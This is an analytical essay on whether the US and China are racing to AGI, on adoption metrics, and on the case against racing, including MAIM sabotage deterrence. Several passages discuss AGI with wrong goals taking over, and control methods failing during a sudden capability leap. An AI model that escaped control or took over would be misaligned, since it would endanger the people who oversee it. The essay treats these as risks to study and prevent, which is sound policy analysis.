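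The state security minister, Chen Yixin, sounded more like the American hawks in September 2026, when he called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* reports that he wanted China to control its own key technologies, including advanced chips. He worried mostly about foreign powers using AI to spread rumours, steal data and attack infrastructure. This is rivalry, but Chen did not present it as a race to AGI.

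Observers will learn even less from now on by counting official uses of the word "superintelligence". At the summit between Trump and Xi that month, American officials used "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. According to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the U.S. formulation". If Chinese diplomats start using the term, it may only be out of politeness.

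The Chinese government's response to Mythos, Anthropic's model that finds security flaws, looks more like racing than anything it has said. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report, describes alarm in Beijing when the model appeared and pressure on Chinese companies to match it. In August one of them, Z.ai, said it had. The government was hurrying because a rival had something dangerous. But it wanted a particular ability with an obvious use in espionage and defence, which a government can want without having any view about AGI.

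### What the spending shows

In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's Believer sees this as proof of commitment. The Skeptic notes that it comes to $28 billion a year, which has to cover robots, new materials and drones as well as AI models. Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners, was meant to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, promised the equivalent of $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

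These figures are from early 2025, and some have changed a lot. At the time, ChinaTalk put DeepSeek's value between $1 billion and $10 billion. By July 2026 investors valued it at about $52 billion, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

It is also hard to tell from China's low spending whether it lacks the desire to race or the means. The Believer says that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if American export controls let them buy the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small data centres that often stood half idle. This is a good argument about the government, since a state bent on AGI would presumably have gathered the chips together, but a weaker one about the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026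 that computing power was the company's biggest constraint and that China's main gap with the United States was in resources rather than know-how.

### What the companies say they want

Several Chinese company heads have named AGI as their goal, in terms similar to those used in San Francisco. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said at an event attended by senior Beijing officials that he wants to found a long-term AGI organization in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*.

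NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* described a keynote by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, in Hangzhou in the autumn of 2025, at which a giant screen displayed the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". Some Americans took it as a sign that China cared about more than practical applications.

Alibaba's share price rose to record levels after the speech, so investors reward talk of superintelligence in China as well. Anyone who discounts Altman's claims about a race because OpenAI wanted money should discount Wu's for a similar reason. An "AGI Bar" that opened in Shanghai mocks the hype by advertising itself as all about bubbles, as Qian reports in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*. Not all Chinese executives talk like Wu. Robin Li of the search company Baidu has said that nobody knows how to reach AGI yet, and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei says that China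 should use AI to solve practical problems and leave the larger questions to the Americans.

Those who do want AGI may not mean what Americans mean by it. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence needs a body. In their view, a model first learns to handle images and sound as well as text, then learns to predict the effects of its actions, and then controls a robot and learns from the results of what it does. A model would improve far more slowly this way than by rewriting its own code, because robots have to move around in the real world. If this is how China pursues AGI, even a determined effort would progress more slowly than Aschenbrenner fears.

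But two of the leading companies don't fit that description. According to Now Finance's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*, Liang told the investors that today's AI most lacks the ability to keep learning. Once models can do that, he expects them to speed up AI research by helping to develop better models, which is close to the American idea of an intelligence explosion. He expects intelligence in robots only after that. In July 2026 Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. Tang also promised billions of dollars for safety research, mainly on how AI makes decisions.

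Other organizations do similar work without using that vocabulary. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented it as a contribution to the AI+ initiative. Qian thinks both were building useful tools and describing them in terms that Chinese officials reward, not hiding anything.

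### Two governments, two sets of companies

ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic in the debate over whether China is racing to AGI, mainly because of the evidence about the government. It adds that the question treats China as one actor when it is many. It also finds that a few company founders dream of AGI while officials want practical results, which has held up well since.

The distinction somewhat weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument, however. They write that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. If we judge the United States by its companies, we should compare them with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose founders say they want AGI too. If we compare governments instead, Washington is not clearly racing to AGI either. The White House's 2025 plan never mentions AGI, and Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, has dismissed the idea that it is imminent as a harmful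 distraction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a government set on beating China to AGI would be unlikely to keep loosening its limits on selling China powerful chips.

The two countries look more alike than either the hawks or the critics suggest. Each has a government that wants national strength and wide use of AI, and some companies that want AGI. But the American companies have far more money and chips, and American politicians talk about a race much more often. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, with hardly any control over either. In a discussion that Brookings (2026) published in June, a speaker named Edelman said that people in both countries use the race to advance other aims. Edelman thought Americans did this more, while in China the idea was "more baked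 into the dynamic".

Companies can also change what a government wants. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo on AI at a meeting chaired by Xi. Qian notes that the list of research fields in the 2026 Five-Year Plan closely matches the path to AGI that Chinese AI scientists had already described. But such influence is limited. DeepSeek's founder met both Xi and the premier in early 2025, and the government's next annual report still mostly promised AI in more products.

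### Whether China could be hiding a programme

One objection is that China would not announce a real AGI programme. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", the Believer called this diplomatic talk meant to keep Americans calm, and it may have been.

The lack of evidence for a secret Chinese sprint to AGI is a reason to doubt that there is one, but it is a weaker reason if such a programme would be easy to hide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of a secret sprint. They think outsiders would have a 20% chance of seeing no sign of a sprint if it existed, and a 95% chance of seeing none if it didn't. After years without a sign, they should lower their 30% to about 8%. If they instead think China would have a 60% chance of hiding a sprint, they should lower it only to about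 21%.

A programme to build AGI by the usual route would be hard to hide, because it needs huge numbers of chips in a few places, a lot of electricity, and researchers whose colleagues would notice if they disappeared. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a prototype system that would use public data on Chinese researchers, institutions and their work to give warning of such a programme. A sudden stop in publishing can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. China's leading laboratories have not stopped publishing. DeepSeek gives away its models and told investors in 2026 that it would probably keep doing so, which would make little sense if it were at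 the centre of a secret national project.

Still, states have hidden large programmes. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. It then employed tens of thousands of people to make them, and Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until a scientist defected in 1989. China might also not need to hide an AI programme. If Qian is right, Chinese laboratories could openly get a long way toward self-improving AI under headings such as "coding agents" that do not alarm officials in Washington.

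### The missile gap and the German bomb

Americans have overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, politicians, air force officers and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and some official forecasts put the Soviet arsenal at hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had used spy satellite pictures to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was even lower, and the United States was ahead.

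*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The missile gap fits well, since the US Air Force wanted missiles and its contractors wanted to build them. Nikita Khrushchev also contributed to the exaggeration by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out rockets like sausages, because he wanted the West to think he had more than he did. Chinese executives who put superintelligence on a giant screen have different reasons for boasting, but the effect on American listeners could be similar.

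The fear of a German atomic bomb was more reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, Germany had excellent physicists, and nobody outside could see what they were doing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs were possible. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its development effort stayed small. The Allies learned this in late 1944 from papers captured in Strasbourg, by which time the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

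Both cases show that well-informed people can be badly wrong about a rival, and that a programme can continue after the fear that started it has gone. They can't show how often this happens, because they are famous partly for being mistakes. There are also famous cases of underestimating a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

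The comparison with China is also imperfect because the main uncertainty in 1942 and 1960 was about what the rival had. Today anyone can download and test the best Chinese open models, and they are good. Outsiders don't know what Chinese leaders intend. Satellite photographs can't show that, so it would help more to watch for the signs that ChinaTalk proposed in 2025: the government or large investors pooling resources on a much larger scale while also changing their rhetoric. By late 2026 the rhetoric had changed a little, but Lu, writing after the new Five-Year Plan came out, found no concerted government move to centralize computing power.

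### How the story could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because China might start racing if its leaders believed America was racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the same concern, as do the contributors to a Cambridge essay collection described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The feared cycle begins when American politicians announce a race for dominance and cut off China's supply of chips. Chinese leaders conclude that AI must be worth dominating and that they can't rely on foreigners for it, so they spend more on their own chips and models. The Americans then cite this spending as proof that China was racing all along.

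There is some evidence for parts of this argument. The White House published its plan in July 2025, while Chinese and foreign experts were meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A year later, Xi complained about countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which the *Wall Street Journal* took as a jab at the chip controls. He has also pushed for self-sufficiency.

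But it is hard to tell how much of China's effort is a response to American talk. China's 2017 plan for world leadership in AI came before that talk and, by Lu's account, set off the American fears. Beijing's push to match Mythos was a response to a product, and a model that can break into Chinese computers gives the Chinese government a reason to hurry whatever American politicians say about a race.

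## The case that winning means wide use, not being first

The Chinese government seems to want AI in factories, clinics and offices more than it wants AGI, and some American scholars and former officials think this may be the better strategy. They argue that a country gets power from AI by using it throughout its economy and institutions. If they are right, a country that builds the best models can still lose to one that gets more use out of slightly worse ones.

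### Dyes and machine tools

The theory behind this view comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who set it out most fully in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more to a country's rise than early dominance of a new industry. An older theory emphasizes early dominance because the leading country collects most of the profits. General-purpose technologies, like the steam engine, electricity and the computer, keep improving and can be used in many industries. Their main benefits come decades after the invention, because industries have to reorganize around them. Most of those benefits go to the country that spreads the technology most widely.

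In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany dominated the most advanced new industry, chemicals. By 1914 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States, which was behind in chemistry, overtook Britain to become the leading industrial economy.

Ding attributes this to machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal parts so uniformly that workers can assemble them without filing each one to fit. American arms factories developed the method. Toolmakers then sold similar machines to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and an improvement for one customer soon reached the others. New engineering colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could run and adapt the machines, and a common standard for screw threads let one firm's parts fit another's. Britain had invented many of the tools and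 Germany had better scientists, but American industry used far more machinery per worker than British or German industry did.

The United States also had a huge domestic market and cheap raw materials, so it is hard to know how much of its rise to credit to machine tools. Ding also has only three industrial revolutions to study. Still, the third fits his theory well. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because American businesses of every kind put computers to use faster.

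Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that this theory is about economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. It doesn't cover, for instance, a spy agency that needs one very good hacking model and a few hundred people to run it. Ding also thought that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was better at producing new technology than at spreading it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief uses similar reasoning to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that China is probably ahead. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding advised Washington to prepare for "an AI diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI.

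### Five races

Colin Kahl, who was in charge of policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND made a broader version of the argument in 2025, in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their own summary of the article, list five races between the United States and China:

1. **Innovation.** Winning means getting to AGI first. American companies are ahead, but only by months, and being first may not prove decisive.
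2. **National security.** The winner gets a military and intelligence advantage by combining people and AI well. The Pentagon buys technology slowly, while China's government can push companies' inventions into its armed forces.
3. **The economy.** Winning means that AI raises productivity everywhere from logistics to health care, and that the country copes with the lost jobs. America is strong in software and China in factories.
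4. **The world's AI infrastructure.** The winner supplies the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries rely on. For David Sacks, whom they quote, 80% of the world using American technology would be winning, and 80% using Chinese technology would be losing.
5. **The race to the bottom.** Both countries cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. The only way to win is for neither to run.

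Being first matters for infrastructure, because a country that has built its hospitals' software on one supplier's system will find it expensive to switch. It matters much less for the economy. A Chinese factory that uses AI well may take customers from an American one, as in ordinary competition, but it doesn't stop the American factory from using AI too.

### China's version and its targets

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, argues in *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. He gave a House committee the details a month later in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. To save computing power, Chinese laboratories build models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text and that store numbers less precisely. They win users by letting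 anyone download their models. In robotics, Chinese developers have an advantage because China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors. One company, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Chan thinks this pattern comes partly from government policy and partly from the shortage of chips and capital. A company that can't win on scale has good reason to compete on price, whatever it believes about AGI. China's choice is therefore only weak evidence that wide use is the better goal.

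China's State Council issued the AI+ initiative in August 2025. It covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, it sets targets of 70% adoption of AI-powered devices, terminals and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the plan, said the drafters agreed that the biggest safety risk would be a lack of development.

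Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the targets as striking and concrete, but what the percentages count is less clear. A "terminal" can be a phone or a laptop, so someone who replaces an old phone with one that has a built-in assistant might help to meet the target without using the assistant. Wide use also requires a lot of chips, because every answer a model gives takes computing power. American chip controls therefore slow AI Plus as well as the training of new models.

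### What the adoption figures measure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks the United States 24th for use of generative AI, at 28.3% of working-age people in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates was first, at 64%. By the second quarter of 2026, the American share had risen to 33.0% and the country ranked 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The worldwide share was 18.8%.

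All these numbers come from Microsoft, which sells AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The company estimates the share of people who are users from anonymized data on its own platforms and adjusts for other devices and for internet access. The share doesn't reflect how much each person uses AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

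Estimates of adoption depend heavily on how it is measured. Stanford HAI also reports that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, based on a survey that asked Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they used it. That is nearly twice the 28.3% in the ranking.

The Chinese figures are even less certain. In an earlier edition, Microsoft put China at 15.4% and the United States at 26.3%, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). But Microsoft's coverage is thin in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to say with confidence which country uses AI more.

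The ranking would be a poor measure of power even if it were accurate. It put Hungary ahead of the United States in late 2025, though nobody considers Hungary to be winning the race. Ding's theory is about how thoroughly industries reorganize around a technology, and a count of users reveals little about that. In 1900, for example, the number of Americans who had ever used a lathe would have revealed little about how far industry had reorganized around machine tools.

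Industrial robots are closer to what the theory describes. China installed 54% of the world's new ones in 2024, up from 51.1% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. That share covers only robots added in a year, not those already working or the number per worker, and many industrial robots repeat a fixed set of movements without any modern AI. A large share of the world's robots also doesn't guarantee a lead, since Japan had more than half of them around 1990 and still didn't overtake the United States.

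The best evidence that Chinese AI is spreading abroad concerns open-weight models. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads and that developers have built more than 180,000 other models from them. Graylin has spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China and wants narrower chip controls, but Chan also finds that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

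Download counts don't show how many people use a model, though, because one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times, or fetch it once and serve a million customers. The totals also include downloads inside China and leave out most of the best American models, which can't be downloaded. Still, Chinese models do have users abroad. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, and Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes DeepSeek's growing popularity in Africa.

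Even where people abroad do use Chinese models, China may gain less power than Sacks's percentages suggest. A hospital in Kenya that runs Qwen on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing, and Alibaba can't switch the model off. American companies mostly sell access to models on servers they control, so they earn far more and could cut a customer off. China would gain more influence if these users later bought Chinese chips and cloud services, which Graylin expects Chinese companies to offer together eventually.

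Businesses in the two countries report almost the same level of use. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 90% of organizations in North America and 88% in Greater China used AI in at least one part of their work. Respondents described their own employers, and a firm whose marketing staff draft advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. Far fewer organizations used AI that extensively, and in nearly every kind of work, fewer than one in ten used AI agents on a large scale. Agents have improved a lot since, so that number is probably out of date.

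None of these figures accounts for harm. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) would judge countries by net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that put unreliable AI into every hospital by 2027 would do badly by that standard, even though it would do well against the AI Plus targets.

### Whether AI will spread like electricity

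The case for wide use depends on AI remaining a tool that people have to fit into their work, as they did with electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories, and they did not drive about half until around 1920. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, which took managers and engineers a long time to figure out.

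A sufficiently capable AI might work out for itself how a firm can use it. Aschenbrenner expects companies to be able to take on AI systems much as they would remote employees. Such a system could read the firm's manuals, connect itself to the firm's software and learn the job from old emails. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) calls people who expect AGI soon "sprinters" and those who expect AI to spread sector by sector "marathoners". Webster thinks the United States should go all out for AGI if the sprinters are right.

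Microsoft has some evidence that better models spread faster. AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. On GitHub, where programmers share code, coding agents contributed to 83,000 accepted changes in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Microsoft has a commercial interest in these figures because it owns GitHub and sells a coding agent, but a 28-fold rise in ten months is far faster than electricity ever spread. Software may be the easiest field for AI to spread in, however, because the work is already on computers and automatic tests can quickly show whether a change has broken something.

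How much adoption matters to the race depends on how long it takes compared with the leader's head start. Suppose a country gets a new model six months before its rival and adopts it at a steady pace. If its industries need ten years to absorb the model, they are 5% of the way through when the rival catches up, and the result depends mostly on which country is better at adoption. If AI cuts the ten years to one, the leader's industries are halfway through adoption by then.

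The reply to the sprinters is that AI can speed up only some of the steps. Suppose a new factory takes three years, one for design and software and two for permits, construction and waiting for machinery. If an AI did the first year's work in a day, the factory would still take two more years. People without an internet connection can't use a model, however good it is. Microsoft cites poor access to electricity and the internet as one reason only 15.4% of people in the Global South used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 27.5% in the Global North.

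Institutions are also slow to adopt new models. Approving a model for sensitive American military work can take more than a year, according to Graylin, who cites reports that planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for the 2026 operations against Iran. If those reports are right, the armed forces were not yet benefiting from much of America's lead at the frontier.

These limits can change. A government that felt threatened could approve models faster, and a new company built around AI could take customers from older firms without waiting for them to reorganize. For work done entirely on computers, the sprinters may well be right. Physical work is harder to speed up, and very capable AI could make China's strengths there more valuable. If design and research became cheap everywhere, factories, robots and electricity would be the scarce resources. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating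 capacity in 2025, by Chan's figures, and over four years it has added as much as the entire American grid.

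## The case that no one should race

The race to the bottom on safety is the only one of the five races Kahl and Mitre describe that a country can win by refusing to take part. A few philosophers and scholars of international relations think the same about the race to AGI itself, claiming that racing would be bad even for the country most likely to win. Their argument rests on national self-interest, so it doesn't require American leaders to care about China or about humanity in general.

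### Four premises

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, identifies four premises behind the argument for racing: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or probably will. These are close to Aschenbrenner's premises. The paper first grants all four and argues that racing would be dangerous anyway. It later disputes the premises about decisive advantage and about rivals.

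They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as something as bad as 100 million deaths. AGI with the wrong goals might take over. People who control obedient AGI might use it to dominate everyone else. A rival might go to war to prevent that. Smaller disruptions might accumulate until societies could no longer recover. Or people might keep handing decisions to AI because their competitors did, until humans controlled very little. Racing makes all five more likely by taking time and attention away from prevention. Solving alignment removes only the first of these risks.

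Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. But if AI develops twice as fast, researchers get half as long to work with each generation of models. Extra people and computing power for safety could make up for the lost time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to shift both toward capabilities. Testing also loses much of its value in a race, because finding out that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer is able to stop.

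They doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage, mainly because a narrow lead may not be enough and rivals can steal models. They also question whether others are racing, since governments invest fairly little in frontier AI, researchers still move between countries, and developers publish many of their best models. This was a fair description of governments in mid-2025, but it fits the companies less well.

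The argument ends with scores for a country that faces one rival. The authors warn that only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome for the country | Racers' view | Adding the risks | Doubting dominance | Adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racers' view, racing is better whatever the rival does. Adding the risks makes a mutual race worse but doesn't change the choice. Racing still scores 4 against 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 against 0 if the rival races. If winning might not bring dominance, the two choices tie when the rival holds back, but racing is still better when the rival races. Restraint becomes the best response to restraint only when the paper raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation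 would reduce the risks. The paper's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much the two countries could gain by cooperating, and the danger of racing isn't enough to establish it.

However, the table favors racing in one respect, because the risks never lower the score for racing alone. A country that races alone could still lose control of its AI or provoke an attack.

### Accepting the racers' assumptions

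In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that those risks are also a reason for a state not to race alone. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know about this advantage and want above all to survive. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should not want to race.

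If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, or intervene before anyone becomes dominant, so dominance probably requires a sudden leap in capability. Such a leap would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI, because control methods designed for weaker systems are most likely to fail then, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. Losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army.

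Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is. They show that the risk is higher in the situations where racing would be advantageous, but "higher" could mean 2% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 30%. A government's decision about whether to race would depend a lot on which of these is true.

They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With the final scores from *Against racing to AGI*, *p* would have to be above one in three. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that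 inspections far from perfect could still keep both sides out of a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also use a mathematical model to ask whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The argument is weakest in assuming that governments are well informed. A government can understand that superintelligence would be a weapon without believing that it might escape control, and Trump has called the worry about losing control a hoax. Leaders who agree with him will see the choice much as it appears in the first column of the table. Katzke and Futerman also warn that superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could end American democracy. That is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but some leaders might want that power.

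### Why a state might attack first

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn of three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control. At most one country can win, and a country that provokes its rival into racing may be overtaken because the rival is faster.

A race could lead to war because superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers don't attack each other largely because the victim could still hit back. If superintelligence could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile, a country without it would have no reliable way to deter a country that had it. Leaders who saw this coming would have to act before their rival's system was finished, because they might not be able to afterwards.

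Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that an American project will leave them at America's mercy. They think that attacking its data centres would stop the project but carry a 20% chance of nuclear war. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, attacking cuts their risk by more than half. But if they see only a 10% chance that the project will leave them at America's mercy, attacking doubles their risk. Whether an attack looks worthwhile to them therefore depends heavily on how seriously they take superintelligence.

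Katzke and Futerman think a rival could begin an attack with hacking or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The hope that the United States won't respond with nuclear weapons makes an attack more tempting. They also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the sides that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The players faced no real losses, so the game is weak evidence about what governments would do.

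Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- **Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean.** But then they aren't racing, and the main reason for America to race disappears.
- **It keeps the project secret.** This would be hard, because the project would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers.
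- **Its rivals think they can still win.** Then the race must be close, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

The need for a close race is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a large lead so that developers have time to be careful. A larger lead gives China more reason to attack. China might not need to attack if it could steal the leading model, but the theft would also end the lead.

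Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over training runs that look harmless. Past cases mostly support these doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it.

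But governments have run enormous risks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. By then, politicians would find it harder to dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion.

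A race could also cause a war that nobody had planned. Spies can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that hackers had already got into its systems. Even if countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from superintelligence, as the political scientist James Fearon argues, a government that merely suspects its missiles have become vulnerable may be quicker to fire them. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could end up fighting even without an AI race.

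### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Wang is the executive whose company told Trump in January 2025 that America must win the AI war.

Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Because each expects the other to follow through, neither makes such a bid. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can already carry out such attacks. The biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground, most AI companies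 have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The line that rivals must not cross would be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without people doing the research. Governments would explain in advance how they would respond to one, and would avoid fortifying their own projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would give countries some years to move to a system based on inspections.

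Wildeford and Delaney's main objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually tell who launched it, and retaliation is nearly certain to do terrible damage. AI progress comes in small steps that outsiders may not see, and sabotage may fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is meant to stop a project early, not to retaliate. That answers the worry about knowing who attacked, but it doesn't help a government judge which small step is the dangerous one or whether its sabotage would work.

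Fully automated research may also be hard to recognise from outside. When MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, a foreign intelligence service might have struggled to tell whether the real share was 80% or 100%. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes clear that outsiders must be able to detect and stop progress at some stage before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

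Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different problem. A country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it might as well continue if it thinks there is some chance that the sabotage will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending against sabotage would be expensive and slow the project down, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal hostile intentions and justify harsher measures. This gives the country more reason to give in, but only if the threat of harsher measures is believable.

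Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China's threat of sabotage is credible. US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might be too afraid to carry it out. A Lowy Institute article goes further, arguing that when the winner takes everything, deterrence collapses and each side rushes to launch an unsafe system before the other can. That would follow if neither side could stop the other's project in time, but if sabotage works reliably, rushing makes a project a more urgent target.

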